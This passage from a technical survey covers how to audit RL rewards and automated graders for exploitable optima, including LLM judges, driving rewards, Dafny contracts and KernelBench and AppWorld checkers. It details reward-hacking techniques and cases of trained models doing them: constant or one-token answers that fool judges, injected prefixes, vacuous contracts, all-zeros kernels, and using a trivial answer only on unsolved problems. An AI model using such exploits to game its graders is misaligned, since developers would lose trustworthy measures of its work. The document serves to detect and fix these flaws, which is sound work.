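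Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether a passing grade means success, and whether the developers report results properly. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, the grading of seven, and the reporting of all ten. Several items amount to trying simple policies, such as guessing or listing every possible answer, to see if they pass. Another is to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, that score would have exposed an LLM judge that accepted an empty reply wherever the expected answer was "N/A".

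### Constant answers to an LLM judge

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result for a constant answer. Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a "null model" that returned the same text for every instruction to AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that gave a model 805 instructions and used GPT-4 to judge each response against one from a reference model. The null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after a correction for response length, while the best verified real model at the time won 57.5%.

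The team's first constant responses, which only praised themselves or asked for a high grade, won less than 1% of comparisons. A later response won 76.8% by exploiting the judge's failure to separate the text it was grading from the instructions around it. An automated search for a prefix then raised the win rate to its final level. A tester who had stopped after the first responses would have concluded that the judge was sound.

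A year later, much simpler constant responses fooled judges that were given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten responses with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six phrases that announce a solution without giving one. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and one of these responses, and judged whether the response was correct. The table shows how often some of the judges marked these responses correct.

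| Judge | Average over all strings and datasets | Highest for one string on one dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Acceptance rates vary a lot between problem sets, which the averages don't show. Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, but almost never on a set of questions from many subjects. A tester therefore has to try the strings on the problems that training will use.

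Having the judge reason before it answered, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, didn't reliably help. On grade-school arithmetic, this raised the average error of the small Qwen2.5-7B judge from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics, reducing Qwen2.5-72B's error on the same arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. It helped less with open-ended reasoning questions, where the error fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 20,000 additional examples of opening sentences labeled as wrong. The smaller of these judges accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average.

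*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) retested the ten strings, partly on newer judges. It counted a problem as broken if any of the ten strings worked, so its percentages are higher than averages for single strings. Depending on the dataset, the strings broke 79% to 98% of problems for Qwen3-30B and 33% to 99% for Llama-3.3-70B. They broke at most 0.02% for the specially trained judge from the earlier study.

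The two studies got very different results for Omni-Judge, a model built to grade mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted the strings 23.4% of the time on average on MATH, whereas in the retest all ten strings together fooled it on only 0.01% of problems. This may be because the two teams prompted the judge differently. If so, a result holds only for the prompt tested, and a developer who changes the prompt has to repeat the test. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best judges now available.

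In both studies, the string replaced the whole response. When Li and colleagues instead appended strings from their automated search to wrong solutions, the combined responses generally fooled the judges much less often. Testing a constant answer therefore comes closer to measuring the worst case than to estimating what happens when a model makes a real attempt and adds a stock phrase.

### Policies missing from the list

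The method finds only the exploits that its author thinks of, and it is easy to miss one. For example, one driving reward that Knox and colleagues analyzed gave about 7.5 points per second on an empty road for keeping a distance from other cars, and it penalized the car for departing from a desired speed that the agent itself could change. They assumed a constant desired speed of 60 km/h. Under that assumption, the car would get about 550 points on a one-kilometer route for arriving, 175 for crashing halfway and −3,711 for standing still until time ran out. These figures don't cover an agent that lowers its desired speed and then stands still.

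Suppose the agent lowers its desired speed to 12 km/h. It takes five minutes instead of one, still arrives within the time limit, and earns about 2,340 points by the same formula. Driving this slowly on an empty road earns more than four times as much as driving normally. The comparison between crashing and parking couldn't reveal this, because neither policy involves driving slowly. Adding "take as long as possible" to the list would catch this problem, but the next reward function may have a different flaw that the list misses.

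One way to extend the list is to take a correct solution and add an action that ought to matter. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) looks for tools in agent benchmarks that don't work as described, such as one that reports success without saving anything. To test whether these defects matter, the researchers wrote action sequences by hand to reach them, because running the reference solutions can't distinguish a defect that no sequence can reach from one that those solutions happen to avoid. In 1,120 tasks, for example, they kept every reference action and inserted one that suspends a phone line just before the step that tops up its data. AI agents can now write many such exploits, although they too may miss some.

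### Policies that no model would adopt

A high-scoring bad policy, such as handing in a blank page, matters less if a capable model would never adopt it. Seven of the driving rewards scored crashing above parking, yet Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published results. They suspect that designers had noticed the obvious failures during training and adjusted the reward to remove them. All eight teams that described their design process to them had worked by trial and error. But this removes only the failures that appear while somebody is watching, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the trial versions.

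Trained models have also adopted policies that look absurd. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem with stock phrases because one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the judge kept accepting. Training doesn't always find such strings, but nobody can rule them out just because they look silly.

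A trivial policy can also show that a grader would pass less conspicuous bad policies. If τ-bench's grader passes an agent that says nothing, it will also pass one that replies politely but never looks at the booking and changes nothing. A capable model is much more likely to behave like the second agent, and a person reading the transcript is less likely to notice the problem.

Finally, a model can use the trivial policy only on the problems it can't solve. Suppose a model can solve 80% of problems, and its judge is the one from the first section that accepted a punctuation mark on 63% of them. If the judge's errors are spread evenly, giving the mark only on the unsolved problems raises the model's average reward from 0.80 to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.63 ≈ 0.93. Always giving the mark would lower the average to 0.63, so a tester who compares only the two policies' averages could miss the exploit.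 Testers should also compare scores problem by problem, particularly on the problems the model fails.

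## Formal checks of a reward specification

A handwritten list of bad policies can miss one. If a task is small enough to describe completely, with every state, action and transition probability, a solver can search all possible policies and return the bad one that scores highest.

### A linear program for bad optima

The unknowns in this search are the visit counts, written here as x(s,a) for action a in state s. Some sets of numbers belong to no policy, since an agent can't leave a state more often than it arrives there. To rule these out, every count must be at least zero, and the counts for each state s must balance:

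Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′,a′) · x(s′,a′).

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The sum on the right is over all pairs of s′ and a′. Any numbers that meet these conditions correspond to a policy, and dividing x(s,a) by the sum of x over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy chooses a in s.

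The conditions and both returns are linear in the counts, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can do the search:

1. Choose a level b of intended return, and count a policy as unwanted if it gets b or less.
2. Find the highest proxy return among policies whose intended return is at most b.
3. Find the highest proxy return among policies whose intended return is at least b.

Comparing the two proxy returns shows whether the proxy has a bad optimum.

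Suppose a race car chooses at the end of each lap between crossing the finish line, which earns 10 points and ends the race, and driving another lap for a smaller reward. The discount is 0.9 per lap. Let L be the visit count for driving another lap and F the count for finishing. The balance condition is L + F = 1 + 0.9L, so L = 10(1 − F). The intended reward is 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else, so F is the intended return. Policies with F ≤ 0.5 count as unwanted.

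| Points per extra lap | Best unwanted proxy return | Best acceptable proxy return | Bad optimum? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Yes, a tie |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 | No |

When each lap earns 3 points, the best unwanted policy never finishes. When each lap earns 0.5 points, it tosses a coin once to decide whether to finish immediately or never finish. Never finishing would then earn only 5 points, so a tester who compared only "always finish" with "never finish" would report a margin of 5 when the real margin is 2.5.

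When policies tie for the maximum proxy return, a further program can find the worst of them by holding the proxy return at that maximum and minimizing the intended return. At 1 point per lap, the lowest intended return is 0, because a car that never finishes also earns the maximum proxy return of 10.

A written requirement can replace a numerical intended reward. For "never crash", the solver maximizes proxy return among policies whose discounted visit count for crashing is at least a chosen threshold. Discounting gives later crashes less weight, so the threshold must be small if late crashes matter.

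The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, so a grid of 100 cells with four moves per cell needs 400 unknowns. Solvers can find optimal policies in polynomial time, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) note in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

### Model checkers and the number of states

Visit counts show how often things happen but not in what order. A requirement such as "pick up the key before opening the door" therefore needs extra states that record whether the agent has the key. A probabilistic model checker automates much of this work. It takes a model of the environment and a requirement written in logic, and computes the probability that a run meets the requirement, even if runs can go on forever.

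Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used the model checker Storm on neural-network policies trained for three small games. In one, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. The probability of ever colliding with an object was 0 if the policy always took its most probable action, but 1 when the check included every action the policy might sample. This is presumably because a rare mistake is bound to happen eventually, though someone who watched a few games could easily have missed it.

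Gross and Spieker also ran Storm on each game without a policy, which gives a bound on what any policy could do and can be done before training. These runs took 2 seconds or less, on models with up to 40,960 states. Checking the trained policies took up to 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the model.

Checking every state soon becomes impractical as tasks grow. Their game with one agent and two moving obstacles had 15,625 states, because three objects can be placed on a grid of 25 cells in 25³ ways. A fourth object would raise this to about 390,000 and a fifth to almost 10 million. A language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs. No solver can check these one by one, so proofs about larger tasks have to rely on the form of the reward function.

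### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add a bonus to guide an agent toward a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which bonuses are safe in every environment. Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher the closer s is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

B(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

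Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term except the last. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the bonus cannot create or remove a bad optimum.

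If an episode ends at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, and an agent could earn it by ending the episode in a state with high potential. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode can end avoids this.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment, though it may be harmless in others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

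*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic failure. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed toward the goal and losing nothing when it headed back (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

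Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. With a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going back and forth therefore gains 1 each time, and repeating it enough times scores higher than reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in potential between positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step back also loses 3. Going back and forth then gives −2, the same as without a bonus.

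A quick check that needs no solver can show that a bonus is not potential-based. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus adds up to zero around any loop that returns to its starting state, so no potential can produce a bonus with a positive total around such a loop. The points in CoastRunners fail this check because the boat collected them on every circuit of the lagoon.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee. Designers who use such bonuses still have to check for loops that an agent can repeat to gain reward.

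### Turning a requirement into a reward

Potential-based shaping preserves any faults in the original reward. A designer can instead derive the reward from a requirement, usually written in linear temporal logic. This logic describes whole runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so it can express "always avoid the trap, and eventually stay at the goal". Software converts the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and tracks what has happened. The designer combines the automaton's states with those of the environment, attaches rewards to the automaton's transitions, and trains an agent in the usual way.

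Translating a formal requirement into a reward can still produce a bad optimum. Hahn and colleagues examined a translation that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014, which produces several candidate rewards. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that, with suitable penalties and discounting, maximizing one of these rewards would produce a policy that meets the requirement with certainty, if such a policy exists.

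The counterexample is a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner, must never enter the opposite corner, and must settle permanently in one of the other two cells. It can rest or move to a neighboring cell, and chance decides whether it moves horizontally or vertically. Moving once and then resting always meets the requirement. But each candidate reward favors settling in one particular cell, so an agent that lands in the other has a reason to move again, which may take it into the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, the policy that maximizes either reward succeeds only two thirds of the time.

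A different fault appears when something must happen again and again, such as a robot returning to its charger. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that makes the event happen every tenth step forever with one that, with probability 0.5, makes it happen at every step and otherwise never does. If each occurrence earns a reward of 1, the second policy scores higher, averaging 0.5 per step against 0.1, even though it fails half the time.

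To fix both faults, Hahn and colleagues used another kind of automaton and a reward that the agent can collect only once. Each time the agent succeeds, there is a small chance that the run ends with a reward of 1. A policy that keeps succeeding is certain to collect the reward eventually. A policy that succeeds 20 times and then stops collects it with probability 0.88 if the chance is 10%, but only 0.02 if the chance is 0.1%. The researchers prove that if the chance is small enough, every policy that maximizes the expected reward also maximizes the probability of meeting the requirement. If some policy can meet the requirement with certainty, any chance works. Otherwise, how small the chance must be depends on the environment. They trained agents on 21 small models, and a model checker confirmed the success probabilities that the learning algorithm had found.

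The reward in that method is not discounted, which is essential. Suppose an agent should eventually reach a goal and gets a reward of 1 when it does. A quick route reaches the goal on the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. A slow route always reaches the goal eventually, but has only a small chance of doing so at each step after the first.

| Discount factor | Chance of arriving at each step of the slow route | Return, quick route | Return, slow route |
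| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The slow route is the better policy in every row because it always succeeds. Raising the discount factor makes it score higher than the quick route, but if the slow route is made even slower, the quick route scores higher again.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward avoids this problem, even one that depends on the agent's full history. If each reward is between 0 and 1, rewards after step t are worth at most γᵗ/(1−γ) in total. A route to the goal can therefore be so slow that almost all of its discounted reward comes before it arrives, while the run still looks the same as one that never will. Any reward that ranks quick success above failure must then also rank a sufficiently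 probable quick success above a guaranteed but very slow one. The same argument works for safety requirements. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) summarizes the result as ruling out translations that preserve both optimal and near-optimal policies.

The theorem concerns a single reward that must work for all transition probabilities. A tester who knows an environment's transition probabilities can choose a discount factor close enough to 1 for that environment and confirm the choice with the linear program.

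Using the long-run average reward avoids part of the problem. If the agent gets 1 at every step after reaching the goal, its expected average equals the probability of getting there, because any finite delay becomes negligible. But Alur and colleagues show that when the requirement is for an event to keep recurring forever, no single reward rule of this kind works in every environment, since the event may happen less and less often without ever stopping. They left open whether a rule tailored to an environment's states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) constructs such a rule, along with an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit.

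### Formal specifications as graders

Most of these difficulties come from long runs. When a language model writes a single program and a checker returns pass or fail, the expected reward is the probability of passing. The remaining question is whether the check captures the task.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each piece of code has a contract made up of preconditions, which define the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the result. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets its postconditions for every allowed input. It may fail to find a proof for correct code, but it shouldn't accept code that violates the contract. This removes false positives caused by testing too few inputs, but not those caused by a bad contract.

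In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks derived from programming problems. The grader gave full reward to verified programs and partial credit to those that compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. However, the programs became short and repetitive, so Tan read the outputs logged during training for five of the tasks.

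One contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model earned full reward by returning a constant. This is a false positive, because the constant is a wrong answer to the original problem. Another contract contained a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model earned full reward by returning the helper's output. That output is correct, but the task no longer tested whether the model could write the algorithm. Five tasks are enough to show that both faults exist, but too few to show how much of the 0.581 they explain.

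Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks for difficulty, for how well the contract matched the problem, and for how much of the solution the contract leaked. Tan kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks in a wider collection, including some with mild leaks. Training on these raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but it then fell to 0.097. The drop from 0.581 doesn't measure exploitation, because the new set drew on more sources, excluded the easiest tasks and required a different output format.

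A 30-billion-parameter model that saw the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts went from solving 5.4% of held-out tasks to solving 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract gives a rise from 9.7%, but that was the smaller model's final score with a single attempt.)

### Contracts that permit anything

The opposite task, where a model writes a contract for existing code, is even easier to exploit. The model can write a *vacuous* contract, which permits any behavior because its postcondition is true of every result or its precondition excludes every input. The verifier accepts such a contract for any program.

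Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models on this task and saw them leave out clauses that were hard to verify and write trivial ones instead. When the only rewards were for compiling and verifying, more contracts passed, but fewer were as strong as the reference contracts. The researchers added a further reward if the verifier could prove both of the following:

- Every input that the reference allows is also allowed by the new contract.
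- For those inputs, any result that meets the new postconditions also meets the reference's.

The precondition check catches contracts that exclude every input, and the postcondition check catches contracts that accept every result. With this reward, slightly fewer contracts passed verification, but their quality improved substantially.

Comparing contracts in this way requires a reference. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the program itself instead. Its method, which is related to mutation testing, runs the program on some inputs, replaces the outputs with wrong ones, and measures the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects. In one example, the program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it returns 5, and the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty list, the wrong output is 99.

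A contract that requires a non-empty list and a result no smaller than any element rejects only the 3 and scores 0.25. Another contract drops the precondition and adds that the result for a non-empty list must come from the list. It scores 0.75, missing only the empty list. Both contracts pass the verifier, so a reward based on verification alone couldn't distinguish them. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, training with this score improved a 7-billion-parameter model's verification rate by about 50% and its completeness by about 26% on a benchmark unlike the training data.

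The score depends on the program being right. If the program has a bug, a contract that describes the bug precisely gets full marks.

Someone who plans to use contracts as graders can also ask a solver whether any allowed input has two different results that both meet the postconditions. If none does, every program that verifies gives the same results. Otherwise, either the task has several right answers or the contract is too weak. Tan's "not negative" contract fails this check because 0 and 1 both satisfy it. The check doesn't detect the leaked helper, whose contract allows only one result for each input. To prevent that leak, a developer can mark the helper as *ghost* in Dafny, so that contracts can refer to it but compiled code can't call it. A model could still copy the helper's formula.

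None of these studies uses a solver to find the highest-scoring unwanted policy under a given reward. Gross and Spieker checked trained policies, Hahn and colleagues worked out their counterexamples by hand, and Yan and colleagues compared one contract with another. The methods for such an audit are standard, but it is unclear how often anyone uses them on a reward before training.

### Faults outside the proof

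A proof applies only to the environment as modeled. If an engineer had modeled the boat race with targets that never reappear, a solver could have correctly proved that racing was optimal in that model. A model that has no states for the computer running the tests can't represent a policy that alters the results. Tan's later grader handled this kind of problem separately, by penalizing outputs that changed the contract or told the verifier to skip part of the proof.

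The written requirement can also be wrong, and getting it right takes a lot of work. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that writing formal specifications for 50 beginner-level programs can take two computer scientists about 220 hours. To avoid this work, they had a language model write the reference contracts for their 20,000 training programs, and people only spot-checked the results. A contract that matches one of these references is at least as strong as the reference, but the reference itself may be too weak.

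## Mutation testing of graders

*Mutation testing* needs only a correct solution and a grader that runs, whereas a solver needs a complete description of the task, which few code graders come with. A tester introduces one fault into the solution, submits the resulting mutant, and checks whether the grader rejects it. Repeating this with many faults shows what share the grader catches.

Software engineers invented mutation testing to evaluate the tests they write for their own programs. It relies on two assumptions. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) describes the first, the coupling effect, which is that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. If so, a computer can plant thousands of simple faults to stand in for the complicated mistakes people make. The second, from *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program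 Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues), is that when competent programmers get a program wrong, it is still close to a correct one.

### The mutation score

Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers. The correct version returns a if a > b and otherwise returns b. The grader has one test, which checks that a = 5 and b = 2 give 5.

| Mutant | Result for 5 and 2 | Grader | Faulty? |
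| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns a if a < b, otherwise b | 2 | Rejects | Yes |
| Adds 1 to the result | 6 | Rejects | Yes |
| Always returns a | 5 | Accepts | Yes |
| Returns a if a ≥ b, otherwise b | 5 | Accepts | No |

The last mutant differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then either one is the right answer. It is an *equivalent mutant*, and the grader is right to accept it. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

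mutation score = K / (M − E),

where M is the number of mutants, E is the number of equivalent ones, and K is the number of faulty ones that the grader rejects. Here the score is 2/(4 − 1), or 67%. Without the correction it would be 50%. Adding a test with a = 2 and b = 5 catches the third mutant and raises the score to 100%, but the uncorrected figure stops at 75%, and only a test that rejects correct code could raise it further.

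Even the corrected score does not measure false negatives. A grader that accepted only an exact copy of the reference solution would get a perfect mutation score but reject every other correct solution. Testers also need to check how often the grader accepts correct solutions that differ from the reference.

E is hard to find because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. A tester can avoid the problem by counting only mutants proven faulty by a *witness*, an input on which the correct solution passes and the mutant fails. The calculation excludes mutants without a witness because they may be equivalent or may have faults that nobody has exposed yet.

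### A benchmark for GPU kernels

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, used mutation testing on the grader of KernelBench, a benchmark that asks models to write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Its official check runs a kernel on five random inputs and compares each number in the output with the result of a reference program. A number passes if

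|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|.

Developers also use the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning.

For 188 of the benchmark's problems, a language model wrote a correct kernel, which the researchers checked against the official reference. They then applied 124 rules, such as "replace a plus sign with a minus sign", wherever they fitted:

1. The rules produced 10,303 mutants.
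2. Of these, 1,594 didn't compile, and another 456 duplicated another mutant or changed nothing in the compiled kernel, which left 8,253.
3. The researchers found a witness for 7,384 of them.
4. The official check rejected 6,136 of the proven faults and missed 1,248, or 16.9%.

The other 869 mutants remain undecided. If all of them were faulty, the official check would have missed 25.7% of faults, so the true miss rate for this set of mutants lies between 16.9% and 25.7%. A less thorough search for witnesses would have made the grader look better. A language model wrote inputs that exposed 431 mutants that had survived all earlier inputs. Without those inputs, the measured miss rate would have been about 12%.

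The misses were much more common for some kinds of fault than for others.

| Kind of fault | Example | Proven faults | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Subtracts instead of adding | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Swaps two axes of a table | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Breaks ties the wrong way | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skips the last, partly filled block of data | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Threads don't wait for one another | 400 | 27.8% |
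| Precision | Stores results with too few digits | 271 | 78.6% |

(The counts by kind add up to 7,362, which is 22 short of the total.)

Arithmetic faults make up 45% of the mutants, mainly because kernels contain a lot of arithmetic. If the six kinds of fault counted equally, the miss rate would be 28% instead of 17%. The overall rate therefore depends on which faults the testers chose to plant, and the breakdown by kind is more useful to someone repairing the grader. The miss rate for precision faults also depends heavily on a single rule, which rounds a result to 16 bits before storing it. The official check missed 169 of the 183 mutants made by this rule, and about half of the other precision faults.

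Most of the misses come from the choice of inputs. The official inputs have sizes that fill every block of data exactly, so code for a partly filled block never runs. In many problems, all input values lie between 0 and 1. A common step in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero, and a kernel that skips this step still gives the right answer whenever the inputs contain no negative numbers. Drawing more random inputs from the same range cannot reveal the omission.

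Missed faults are also unevenly spread across problems. The check missed 10% of proven faults on the median problem but 40% to 73% on the worst ones, so a developer choosing training tasks has reason to calculate a score for each problem.

### An all-zeros answer that passes

One KernelBench problem shows what a tolerance can hide. The kernel has to compute a *softmax*, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

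outputᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ).

The list has 393,216 entries, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 millionths. A kernel that computes nothing and returns only zeros therefore has an average error of about 2.5 millionths. The check allows an error of 0.01, about 4,000 times as much.

This kernel would pass on any official input. Every xᵢ is between 0 and 1, so every exponential is between 1 and 2.72. The largest possible output is therefore about 2.72/393,216, or 7 millionths, far below 0.01. With a list of only 64 numbers, the average output would be about 0.016, and the same check would reject the zeros.

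The all-zeros kernel gets the same correctness score as a correct kernel, so the check has a bad optimum on this problem. KernelBench also measures speed, and the all-zeros kernel could well be faster because it skips the calculation.

### When harsher inputs reject correct work

Using more extreme inputs and a tighter tolerance can make a grader reject correct kernels. Computers round after each addition, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. The difference matters most when large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, because the rounding errors grow with the numbers while the result, and therefore the permitted error, stays small. Du and colleagues found that multiplying the inputs by 300 pushed a correct kernel past the official tolerance in a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs. Inputs that all had the same sign could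 be much larger without causing this problem, because the result and the permitted error grew with them.

One improved check they examined was a fuzzing recipe, which tests kernels on random inputs of widely varying size. It detected 86.2% of proven faults in a larger pool that also included whole neural networks, but it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Its inventor had released no code, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description, and the original might behave differently. In an early version of their audit, they had rebuilt another improved check incorrectly. They guessed that it multiplied its inputs by 10,000, and their version rejected correct kernels, but the published factor was 3.

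In training, a false rejection gives a correct solution the same reward as a failure. A tester who makes a grader stricter should therefore run correct solutions on every new input and discard any input on which they fail. Some problems have no usable input. For two neural networks in KernelBench, the official reference program differed from a more precise version of itself by more than the tolerance, so the check cannot reliably be used to judge solutions to those problems.

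The check that used a factor of 3 was KernelBench-Verified, an improved version of the benchmark from 2026. It added four variations of the inputs and reduced the tolerance to 0.001. Together these raised detection by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. All four variations multiply the inputs by a constant without changing their dimensions, so they cannot expose code that fails only on partly filled blocks. Without planted faults, KernelBench-Verified's developers could not measure the two contributions separately or see what they had missed.

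Choosing inputs based on which faults they expose worked much better than adding more random ones. The researchers recorded which inputs exposed which mutants, then had an algorithm repeatedly add the input that exposed the most mutants not yet caught.

| Inputs per problem | All proven faults | Faults not used to choose the inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five random (official) | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| One chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
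| Two chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Five chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The best pair usually combined one ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness. Ordinary inputs are still needed because 90 mutants failed only on them. The last column gives the fairer test, although its faults came from the same 124 rules as the faults used to choose the inputs.

A language model can also write the inputs if it is told what to look for. Given a general warning that tests may miss subtle bugs, a model wrote inputs that caught 42.9% of 1,154 mutants that had survived all the official inputs. Showing it ten of the mutants raised this to 57.3%. Describing the kinds of fault and the safe limits on input size instead raised it to 61.0%, though the model also had more attempts in that condition. When shown the ten mutants, the model tailored its inputs too closely to them, according to the researchers.

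### Runs that do the task and something else

For agents that use software, mutation testing alters a sequence of actions. A correct run must make the requested change (the *postcondition*, as in the Dafny contracts of the previous section) and leave everything else alone (the *frame condition*). If someone asks an agent to send a colleague a payment request for $20, the postcondition is that the colleague has received the request. The frame condition rules out a second request, a request to somebody else, or any other change to the account.

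Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the graders of two benchmarks check both. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for payments, music and the like, while WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items in a business program called ServiceNow. The audit worked as follows:

1. Take the benchmark's own correct run for a task.
2. Edit it by hand to leave out some work, enter a wrong value, or make a change that nobody requested.
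3. Carry out the edited run from a fresh start, using the benchmark's normal actions.
4. Inspect the stored data separately to see whether the edit had the intended effect.
5. Run the original grader.

A pass counts as a false positive only if the separate inspection confirms that something is wrong. This requirement was essential in AppWorld, where Abrich repeated the last action that changed data in each of 48 tasks. The grader accepted 39 of the edited runs, but in 33 of those the repetition produced no further change that the inspection could count, for example because the app had ignored it. Treating every edited run as faulty would have suggested that the grader missed 81% of errors. The grader accepted 6 (40%) of the 15 runs in which the repetition did change the data.

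Those 6 duplicates came from two task templates with three variants each. In one, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner, and in the other it has to add songs to a queue. The payment grader matches new requests to the expected ones by recipient, so a duplicate request matches the same entry as the original. Neither template's grader counts the new records. With a count added, the graders rejected all 6 duplicates and still accepted all 6 correct runs.

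WorkArena's form grader is meant to enforce a frame condition. It checks the requested fields directly, and a script on the web page sets a warning flag if any other field changes. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. Abrich scheduled 84 runs that would each fill in an extra field, but 48 failed for technical reasons, such as a field being read-only. He ran the grader once per run, after submission, and it accepted all 36 valid runs. These covered only 12 fields on two kinds of form.

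Some agents trigger the grader after every action, so Abrich tested that too. The grader then caught the extra field whenever the agent filled it in first. When the agent filled it in last, the grader caught it in all 4 cases where it was a drop-down menu, but in none of the 8 where it was a text or reference field. This is probably because a text field registers a change only when the user leaves it, which here happens on the click that submits the form. A modified grader that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

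In contrast, no omission or wrong value produced a false positive. The two graders rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and the 9 they accepted were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value by default. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so this difference may partly reflect where he looked. But he cites a study by Sun that found a similar pattern in another benchmark, ToolSandbox. In that study, the graders of three benchmarks rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes to stored data, and all 10 they missed were side effects.

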